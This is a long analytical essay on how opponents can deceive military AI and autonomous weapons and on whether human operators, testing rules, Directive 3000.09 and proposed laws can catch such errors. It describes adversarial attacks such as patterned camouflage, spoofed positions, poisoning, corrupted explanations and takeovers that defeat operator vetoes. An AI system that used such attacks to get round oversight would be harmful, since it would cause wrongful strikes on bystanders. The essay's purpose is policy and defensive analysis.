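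A weapon can be worth having even if an opponent sometimes defeats it. Aircraft have carried flares against heat-seeking missiles for decades, and air forces still buy the missiles. By that standard, an autonomous weapon needs only to work well enough to justify its cost.

Danks considers a similar objection, that gathering information has always involved deception, and answers that AI can fail in ways no person would, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. This answer matters most when deception leads a weapon to attack the wrong target. A missile that follows a flare usually explodes in empty sky, but a weapon that misclassifies a bus may hit it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* attributes the added danger of autonomous weapons to the harm they can do rather than to any new kind of failure. So although the precedent of older weapons is a good answer to people who say that a weapon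 must never miss, it does little to address concerns about whom the weapon might hit instead. There is still little public evidence, however, that an opponent can make a weapon attack a chosen bystander.

Neither side can settle the matter with results from fielded weapons. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions, states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks remain "largely unknown". In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year contract to help evaluate air and ground systems for the programme, including in field tests.

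## Whether a human operator would catch the error

No known defence makes a learned model fully reliable, so an obvious safeguard is a person who can stop the weapon. Most patterns that fool a classifier don't fool people, so Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that deception of the machine may be tolerable if someone is there to notice it, and recommends keeping humans "in (or on) the loop". A person in the loop must approve an attack before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can call it off.

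A human operator can stop the software's error only if four conditions hold in the same engagement. The operator must see the error or learn of it from another source, have time to act, have a working link to the weapon, and be confident enough to overrule the display. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones do, the operator stops only about 66% of errors (0.9⁴).

### What the operator can see

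An operator is most likely to catch the error when looking at a clear picture, such as one of a bus that the software has labelled a tank. Even if an attacker altered the image in a way that people can't notice, the operator still sees a bus. But Danks points out that some systems process data on the sensor and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may be lost before it reaches the operator. Danks therefore limits the recommendation to tasks in which a person can be directly involved. Sifting huge volumes of surveillance data is often not such a task, and an attack on the software that does it could distort what commanders believe before anyone considers a strike.

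An operator who only approves or rejects proposed targets cannot correct a miss. If the software does not detect a painted truck, it will not present the truck for review.

People also misread images. *Out of three or four in a room*, an article on the military use of aerial images, describes an Israeli attack that killed four children and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation blamed misinterpretation of the drone images. Checking the same images again might not have revealed the error.

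### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory. No enemy had deceived the batteries, but the shootdowns are still among the best-documented cases of crews failing to catch an automated weapon's mistake.

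Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown. Because enemy missiles were rare and the batteries engaged only nine, a system that was nearly always right about aircraft could still be wrong in two of its 11 engagements.

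The crews had little independent information to check against. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak connections even to its own headquarters. An Army briefing called for a way to let controllers talk directly to aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also said 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had eroded operators' skill at keeping track of other air traffic.

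Hawley also blames automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automation. Earlier tests had revealed that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not include the warnings. Crews practised rote drills in a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question". This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody measured the bias. The general who commissioned the study already suspected "absolute trust in automation", and the Board says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

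Both Hawley and the Board recommended giving operators more control, but that proved hard to put into practice. The Army Research Laboratory reported that a Patriot unit training on new software in 2005 and 2006 completed the training events without meeting its performance objectives.

Poor information was also involved in a more recent shootdown, in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a series of rapid missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship had other sources of information, including a network for sharing aircraft positions. But the network kept dropping out, identification signals were stale or missing, and the watch team did not know which functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's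 *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues did not challenge the decision strongly enough.

### Time and a working link

Patriot's procedure was largely automatic because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew could not consider each shot. The Board concluded that this procedure was poorly suited to a war with nine missiles in 30 days. But even when attacks are rare, a crew that believes a missile is diving on its own radar has very little time to investigate.

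Supporters of greater autonomy expect human operators to have less time. CSIS argues that future unmanned warfare will demand more data processing and faster decisions than human operators can manage. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to coordinate strikes on 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one target every 86 seconds. A force could assign more reviewers, but it adopts such software partly to need fewer people. Using Maven, a US Army corps with 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000.

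One of the strikes on that first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause and that Maven's role is still in question. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to get newer data.

Remote supervision also depends on a communications link, which may be jammed. A link that works 95% of the time in training may work much less often near an enemy's electronic-warfare units, where attempts to deceive the weapon are also more likely. A force should therefore judge supervision by how reliable the link is near those units, not by its average reliability.

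### Whether operators overrule the display

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a system's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested errors of commission among future officers. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

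In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. But the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

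Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which cadets were right from the start, received correct advice and kept their answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 × 4/9).

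Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. Operators could misplace their trust in a weapon under attack in the same way, since good results in earlier tests are weak evidence of how it will handle a new deception.

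Experiments with serving personnel also found distrust of AI. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the study's researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but a general reluctance to approve strikes does not show that operators would spot a particular wrong recommendation. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly found, in realistic simulations, that people may give AI advice no weight.

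Studies of automation bias may conflict partly because they tested different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers paid by the task. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is somewhat encouraging for armed forces.

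None of these experiments reproduces a long watch over a system that almost never fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A perception system that works well for months may therefore leave its operators poorly prepared when an opponent deceives it. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the errors that would matter if an attack made a bus disappear from the display or stopped a warning from sounding.

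Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. Keating relays reports that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think related reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, a more sceptical operator would have corrected few errors, because commanders had already accepted them.

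In another case, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear-weapons components. Someone discovered the error in time, but aircraft were already in the air. Keating says this appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but that nobody has explained how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

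### The case for meaningful human control

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that the possibility of deception strengthens the demand for meaningful human control. This principle requires people to keep real authority over the use of force, and it goes further than the US directive's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The laws of war require forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, but an opponent could make a weapon confuse the two in ways that no soldier would. Even a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average could make a disastrous mistake in conditions its designers had not expected, so a person should remain as a "fail-safe".

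Amoroso and colleagues argue that operators need to understand what data the machine is using and why it recommends an attack, rather than just press a button. But opponents may be able to corrupt the machine's explanation too. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that a classifier still labeled it a truck, but the explanation for that label was based entirely on the cloudy sky. This complicates the Israeli study's encouraging finding that extra information made people more willing to rely on the AI.

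The article supports limits proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would restrict targets, area, duration and scale, and require human supervisors who can intervene. Deception makes the ban on unpredictable weapons harder to apply, because a weapon that is predictable in trials may not be under attack. To check compliance, Amoroso and colleagues favour having each weapon securely record evidence of its operators' involvement.

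Their argument shows that a weapon needs some protection against errors its software cannot detect, but not that a person will provide it. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that opponents can attack decision-support software, so a person may decide based on false information. Someone who accepts their view can answer that the force should not use the weapon where proper supervision is impossible. The disagreement with CSIS is then over whether the added risk to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage of giving up weapons that can operate through jamming.

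Those who agree with CSIS can add that people also choose wrong targets without AI. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, in which case a pilot probably made the mistake. Kahn and colleagues say that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under stress and shot the plane down.

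These cases are good evidence that human control can't guarantee correct targeting, but they don't show that removing people would reduce errors. The Patriot crews failed to overrule a system that was wrong, but the Vincennes crew made the error themselves by overruling a correct system. If people and software tend to make different mistakes, requiring both to agree before an attack could prevent some of each, though it would also mean missing more valid targets.

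### Three forms of supervision

An operator can approve each strike, supervise with a veto, or set limits before launch and then let the weapon act. The first two differ most when the operator cannot respond. Suppose the software has selected a wrong target. Let *q* be the chance that the operator has the link and the time to decide, and *c* the chance that the operator then recognises the mistake. The chance that the attack goes ahead is

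with approval: *q*(1 − *c*)

with a veto: 1 − *qc*

If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the weapon attacks the wrong target 10% of the time under approval and 60% of the time under a veto. But approval also prevents many correct attacks. If the operator accepts 90% of valid targets, the weapon attacks 45% of them under approval and 95% under a veto. A veto that works well in an exercise with a reliable link can therefore offer little protection once an opponent disrupts the link. Designers could make the weapon abort its attack whenever it loses contact, but it would then miss valid targets much as it would under approval.

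Limits set in advance don't require a communications link or a quick reaction from the operator, but they can fail if an opponent has compromised the part of the weapon that enforces them.

| Compromise | Approving each strike | Supervising with a veto | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion that hides a target | Rarely helps, because the software requests no approval | Helps only if the operator is also watching the scene | Do not help |
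| A bus labelled as a tank | Can stop the attack if the operator sees a clear picture | Can stop it if the operator also reacts in time | Protect buses only if none are in the area |
| A realistic decoy | Helps only with information from another source | Helps only with another source and enough time | Can cap the number of munitions wasted |
| Jamming of the command link | Prevents the attack, including a valid one | Fails unless the weapon breaks off | Still work |
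| A spoofed position | Can stop the attack if the operator can check the location | Can stop it if the operator checks in time | Area limits may fail, but a fuel limit still works |
| Poisoning | Can stop a visible mistake | Can stop a visible mistake in time | Restrict the harm but leave the fault in place |
| Takeover | Fails if the intruder can forge approval | Fails if the intruder can block the veto | Work only if the intruder cannot change them |

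The choice also depends on the task. A crew defending a ship against fast missiles may have to settle for a veto and strict limits on where and when the automatic mode operates. A loitering munition searching for trucks can often wait for approval, so commanders have less reason to let it attack on its own unless they expect to lose the communications link.

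## What military rules require and how testing is done

When US officials review a weapon under Directive 3000.09, long before a crew receives it, they partly decide how closely people will supervise it. The directive is also supposed to ensure that someone has tested whether the weapon can withstand an opponent. The current version dates from January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

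### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The words "realistic and practicable" allow testers to ignore attacks that work only in a laboratory. Striped paint on a truck clearly qualifies. A pattern inserted into a weapon's video stream, as in the Dutch study of military vehicles, would qualify only if the testers believed an enemy could get into the weapon's computers. Testers need a limit because they can't try everything, but this one depends on predicting what an enemy can do. The Pentagon left its Predator video unencrypted for years because it misjudged what its enemies could do.

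For weapons that use AI, the directive is stricter about design than about testing. The armed services must design these weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", but the tests have to show only that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If a weapon's requirements don't mention printed patterns, its model could pass without being tested against them.

The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. The matching provision for AI covers requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles. One of these principles, reliability, calls for testing an AI system within its "explicit, well-defined uses". An opponent will try to push the system outside those uses, as the marines did when they somersaulted towards DARPA's robot.

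The rules on hacking are more specific. Services must test a weapon's cyber defences repeatedly during development to verify that it can survive on networks an enemy is attacking. They must also build in protection against tampering, which matters if an enemy recovers a munition.

Because some attacks will probably succeed anyway, the directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. Officials must check this again before fielding. The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming, but a few days might be suitable for a drone that meets a new kind of camouflage every month.

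All these rules apply only to weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. It would not normally cover a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for an armed one, or command software such as Maven, although corrupted data from either could send a weapon to the wrong place.

### Standards without numbers

The directive sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. Its definition of failure calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. Officials are supposed to demand more evidence when a mistake or a takeover would have worse consequences.

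These phrases could cover weapons with very different rates of unintended engagement. Under the text, an acceptable level could be one in 100 attacks or one in 10,000. A force that launched 5,000 munitions would expect 50 unintended engagements at the first rate and probably one or none at the second.

There is good reason to avoid a single number, because a ship's crew facing incoming missiles might reasonably accept a risk that nobody should accept from a drone searching a town. The directive therefore makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. No such thresholds appear to be public, and an enemy could use published ones to estimate how often a weapon would fail.

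Because of this flexibility, outsiders can't tell a demanding review from a lenient one. Reviewers can also decide what is acceptable after seeing the test results, when they may be tempted to be lenient because cancelling the weapon would be expensive. Setting a threshold for each weapon before testing starts would remove that temptation, even if the threshold stayed secret.

### Who tests and who approves

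Weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary military users use it under conditions meant to resemble combat. The service buying the weapon carries out most of both.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must establish about an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design limits failures, and there is a plan to test against possible enemy actions |
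| Developmental testing | The service, overseen by the under secretary for research | The weapon survives repeated cyber tests and meets its design requirements |
| Operational testing | The service, under standards overseen by DOT&E | The weapon works in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have covered enemy actions, and developers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
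| After fielding | The service, with DOT&E and the under secretary for research | Changes to the weapon or its surroundings have not made more testing necessary |

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others under its oversight. It belongs to the working group that advises the senior reviewers, but it has no vote of its own. The directive's testing rules also apply to weapons outside the office's oversight, but there the service largely checks its own work. Many cheap drones may fall outside that oversight, although forces are likely to use them where jamming and deception are heaviest.

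In December 2024 DOT&E issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD Manual 5000.101). It sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of the programmes DOT&E oversees. Live-fire tests examine what a weapon does to a target and what enemy fire does to the weapon. Operational tests include the crew, so they can reveal whether operators notice a deception, which a test of the model alone can't do.

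Many weapons need no senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down missiles or other objects. A Patriot battery guarding a base would normally be exempt, although Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption makes sense for long-established defences, but it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, not on how easily an enemy could deceive it. Exempt weapons must still go through testing.

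A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Few other published rules make a change in the enemy's behaviour a reason to reopen an approval. But the rule covers only modified weapons. If the enemy finds a new countermeasure and the weapon stays the same, the service must monitor the situation and decide whether more testing is necessary. The senior officials do not have to review the weapon again.

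It is also unclear when retraining a model counts as a substantial change. Reviewing every retrained model would prevent the rapid repairs that the directive requires, but if retraining never counted, a force could replace a weapon's whole perception system through a year of small updates without another review. After a weapon's first operational test, testers must check that updates have not weakened "critical safety features", such as a limit on where the weapon can attack. An updated model could pass that check and still be easier to fool than the one it replaced.

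The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the service must still test the weapon, but no senior official would have to confirm that it did. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Outsiders can rarely find out how these rules and tests work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". The Pentagon can reasonably keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but it would reveal much less by publishing how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected and granted waivers.

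### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In the order, he described much of the office's work as redundant and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

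The cuts leave fewer independent people to examine test plans and challenge optimistic results, but they do not prove that testing has become worse, because the services carry out most tests themselves. According to Eisner, the Government Accountability Office also reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. Adding more rules will not fix that unless there are people to enforce them.

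DOT&E presents the changes as modernisation. In its March 2026 report, the office's acting director, Carroll Quade, promises to overhaul its policies, guidance and manuals, which could include the manual on autonomous systems. Quade also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between tests by contractors, developers and operational testers. A single assessment would combine data from all three and from early use by troops.

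Under this approach, testers join a programme early and can find a weakness while it is still cheap to fix. GAO found that test teams often had only days or weeks with a weapon. Combining data also helps when few munitions are available for trials.

The main danger is that the evidence loses its independence, because a contractor has a financial interest in a good result and chooses the conditions of its own tests. If most of the evidence comes from those tests, a weapon could look robust because nobody tried hard to defeat it. If the final assessment kept data from different sources separate, reviewers could see how much of the evidence came from people trying to make the weapon fail.

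Quade also supports wider use of simulation, because live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible". Simulation lets testers try thousands of attacks without losing munitions. But in the Australian trials with patterned cars, the patterns that worked best on a computer did not work best outdoors. Quade accepts that testers must continually check simulations against physical results, and asks for "significant and sustained investments" in ranges that can imitate enemy systems using AI and electronic warfare. A budget cut of two-thirds would leave the office less able to make sure this happens, although much of the money for test ranges comes from elsewhere in the defence budget.

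### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 orders an update to Directive 3000.09 and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also gave the secretary of war (acting through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI.

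That deadline fell on 3 October, a month after the directive's. Neither a revised directive nor the test methods appear to have been published by early December. The directive could be late. The test methods might exist unpublished, because the memorandum requires officials to submit them to two White House offices for review but to publish them only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification.

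Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of the attacks used in testing would let an enemy see which ones were left out. But companies that supply parts of a weapon need to know which tests their products must pass, and researchers can find mistakes only in methods they can read. The Pentagon could publish the general methods and keep the settings and results for each weapon secret.

The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for a strategy to set baseline security practices. It directs agencies to prioritise research that makes AI more reliable, robust and controllable. These commitments are useful, but none requires a service to withdraw a weapon that performs badly.

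Although the memorandum is about speed, it defines robustness broadly. A robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The directive's reliability principle, by contrast, covers testing only within defined uses. If the standard test methods follow the memorandum's definition, testers would have to examine how a system performs when an opponent creates conditions that its designers never intended. The definition sets no required level of performance, however, so a weapon that consistently worked only 10% of the time would meet it.

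### Speed and caution

The administration argues for moving faster, claiming in the memorandum that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors continued to develop autonomous weapons with little human oversight. On this view, a weapon still under review protects nobody, and the enemy may have adapted by the time it is fielded. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be outdated within six months.

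Security is also a reason for speed, since quick repairs shorten the time an opponent has to exploit a weakness. This supports fast updates to weapons that have already been thoroughly tested. It gives less support to fielding new weapons sooner, because a force cannot correct weaknesses it has not looked for.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will implement new policies before thinking through their consequences, and that taking people out of decisions to kill will make war easier to start. EPIC, a US privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that Congress should write protections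 into the annual defence bill. Much of this criticism concerns surveillance and human control. Weak testing against deception has received less attention, though it could undermine any rule that relies on a weapon behaving as expected.

A defence official answered such concerns by telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, since the directive has a process for approving weapons that work without a human in the loop. If officials believe that a person will check each attack, they may demand less evidence that the weapon can resist deception on its own.

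Horowitz is less worried than the Democrats about the coming revision and trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. They have a strong incentive to do so, since soldiers' lives depend on weapons that work. That incentive is strongest for failures that troops notice, such as a drone that keeps missing tanks, and weaker for a rare attack on bystanders or a weakness that no enemy has used yet.

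A November memo on the new command for unmanned forces describes a one-year sprint, with early deadlines for issuing guidance to the forces, creating robotics careers, talking with Congress about purchasing authority and choosing a commander. None of the milestones Vincent reports is for testing. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the services and DOT&E would normally handle testing, but the command will be under pressure to accept whatever is ready by October 2027.

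### The Coons–Reed bill

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put much of the directive into law. The bill would also make it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with rigorous human oversight.

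| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Three senior officials | Under secretary for research |
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | Under secretary for research, consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until a modified version differs substantially | Three years |
| Responsibility for ensuring robustness | Mostly the service, with oversight from DOT&E and others | DOT&E |
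| AI outside weapons | Not covered | Covered |
| Required failure rate | None | None |

The three-year limit would require the Pentagon to review a weapon again even if nobody had modified it, which the directive does not do. But a weapon can become inaccurate much sooner in a war, as Excalibur shells did in Ukraine, where they lost most of their accuracy within six weeks. An expiry date is a useful safeguard for weapons in storage, but it cannot replace monitoring of those in use.

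Extending the rules to AI outside weapons would cover software that finds or ranks targets. Making DOT&E responsible for robustness would give the job to an office that does not buy weapons. However, Liang points out that the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill is weaker than the directive in some ways. It repeats the requirement that systems work against adaptive adversaries, but leaves out the directive's explicit mention of adversarial attacks and spoofing. It would also leave both approvals to a single under secretary, so the official who approved the start of development would later judge whether the result was good enough.

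The bill's exemptions are also broader than the directive's. Under the directive, a supervised missile-defence system can skip the senior review but must still be tested. The bill's testing rules apply only to weapons covered by its general policy, which excludes supervised missile defences. The directive would still require tests for them, but the Pentagon could remove that requirement by itself. Exempting these systems from the bill's testing rules seems unwise given the Patriot shootdowns.

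Another exemption covers weapons without continuous human monitoring that the secretary finds safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object. This rule could be sensible if the secretary relied on tests against a determined opponent, because a weapon that is safer in peaceful trials may not be safer under attack. The bill does not specify which of these conditions the comparison must use. It also lets the under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year", which is probably a drafting mistake for "no longer than".

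The Senate Armed Services Committee added most of the bill to its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June, with the Republican majority's agreement. Liang reports that the committee's version would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both would help investigators tell an attack from an accident. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, instructing it to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive.

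According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026), the House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December. The research and testing part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, a repository and regional hubs for testing, and an alternative test process for certain programmes. None of the headings in that part mentions reviews of autonomous weapons. The Coons–Reed provisions would amend acquisition law, so their absence from the testing part does not show that negotiators dropped them.

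### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Commanders and project teams must assess an AI system's risks throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. One of the ethical principles behind the rules requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

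The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system. That fits British military safety practice, where a project usually has to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The US directive relies more on named officials approving a weapon at fixed points. A structured argument makes gaps easier to find because a reviewer can ask what evidence supports each step, but it can become a formality if its writers look only for evidence in their favour. The British rules do not set a general pass mark either.

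In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Its reliability principle closely follows the American one and calls for testing of safety, security and robustness within well-defined uses. In a revised 2024 strategy, NATO called for a testing network across the alliance. NATO owns few weapons, so its members still decide whether each weapon is ready. Shared tests would be especially valuable for joint operations, because the safety of one country's aircraft may depend on an ally's weapon recognising it correctly. However, members may be reluctant to show even allies how their weapons fail.

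### What is public about China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia appears to have published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare their testing with American testing. China has set out its position in papers for United Nations talks. In 2018 it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by itself beyond what people expect. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside this description, even if an enemy could easily fool it. A 2021 Chinese paper called on countries to improve the safety, reliability and controllability of military AI but did not explain how to measure them.

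Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and has opposed new binding rules. It has also used more autonomous functions in combat than most countries, which gives its developers experience they could not get on a test range. Ukrainian forces try to defeat Russian drones every day, and Russian engineers can see which ones get through. Combat severely tests whether a weapon hits its target, but developers learn little from it about whether the weapon spares bystanders unless someone records and investigates the mistakes.

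Both countries might test their weapons despite having no public rules, since they have practical reasons to want weapons that work. The lack of public rules weakens the claim that the United States must relax its own testing to keep up, because nobody outside those governments knows how much testing they skip or how many of their weapons fail as a result.

### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers conduct a preliminary review before development and another before fielding, and the services must also have modifications reviewed.

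A lawyer's assessment of an autonomous weapon can be only as accurate as the test results it relies on. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. If a classifier confuses buses with tanks in 1 of 1,000 cases during ordinary trials but in 1 of 10 when an opponent interferes, a reviewer who sees only the first figure could approve a weapon that would be unlawful to use against that opponent. Article 36 does not require any particular test, and countries rarely publish their reviews.

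The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Two of them are that countries developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and that risk assessment should be part of design and testing. The principles are not binding and contain no standard of proof.

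The parties later asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty in force sets a reliability standard specifically for autonomous weapons. Even a protocol agreed at that conference could not be in force yet, because a new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth country consents to it.

A binding standard would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon's resistance to deception depends on software that its owner can replace overnight. A country would have to reveal its test results to prove it had complied, and those results would help its enemies. Governments might more easily agree to require practices such as testing weapons independently, recording each engagement and investigating failures. An outside body could confirm that a country had these procedures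 without learning which attacks its weapons had failed to resist.

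## What tests would show resistance

Even a country that tests its weapons independently and records every engagement must decide which results would justify trusting a weapon against an opponent. Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't define it. Engineers usually build confidence in a machine by running it many times and counting the failures. Autonomous weapons need these trials too, but the trials can't establish whether a weapon would resist deliberate attack.

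### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose a munition goes through *n* independent trials, in conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

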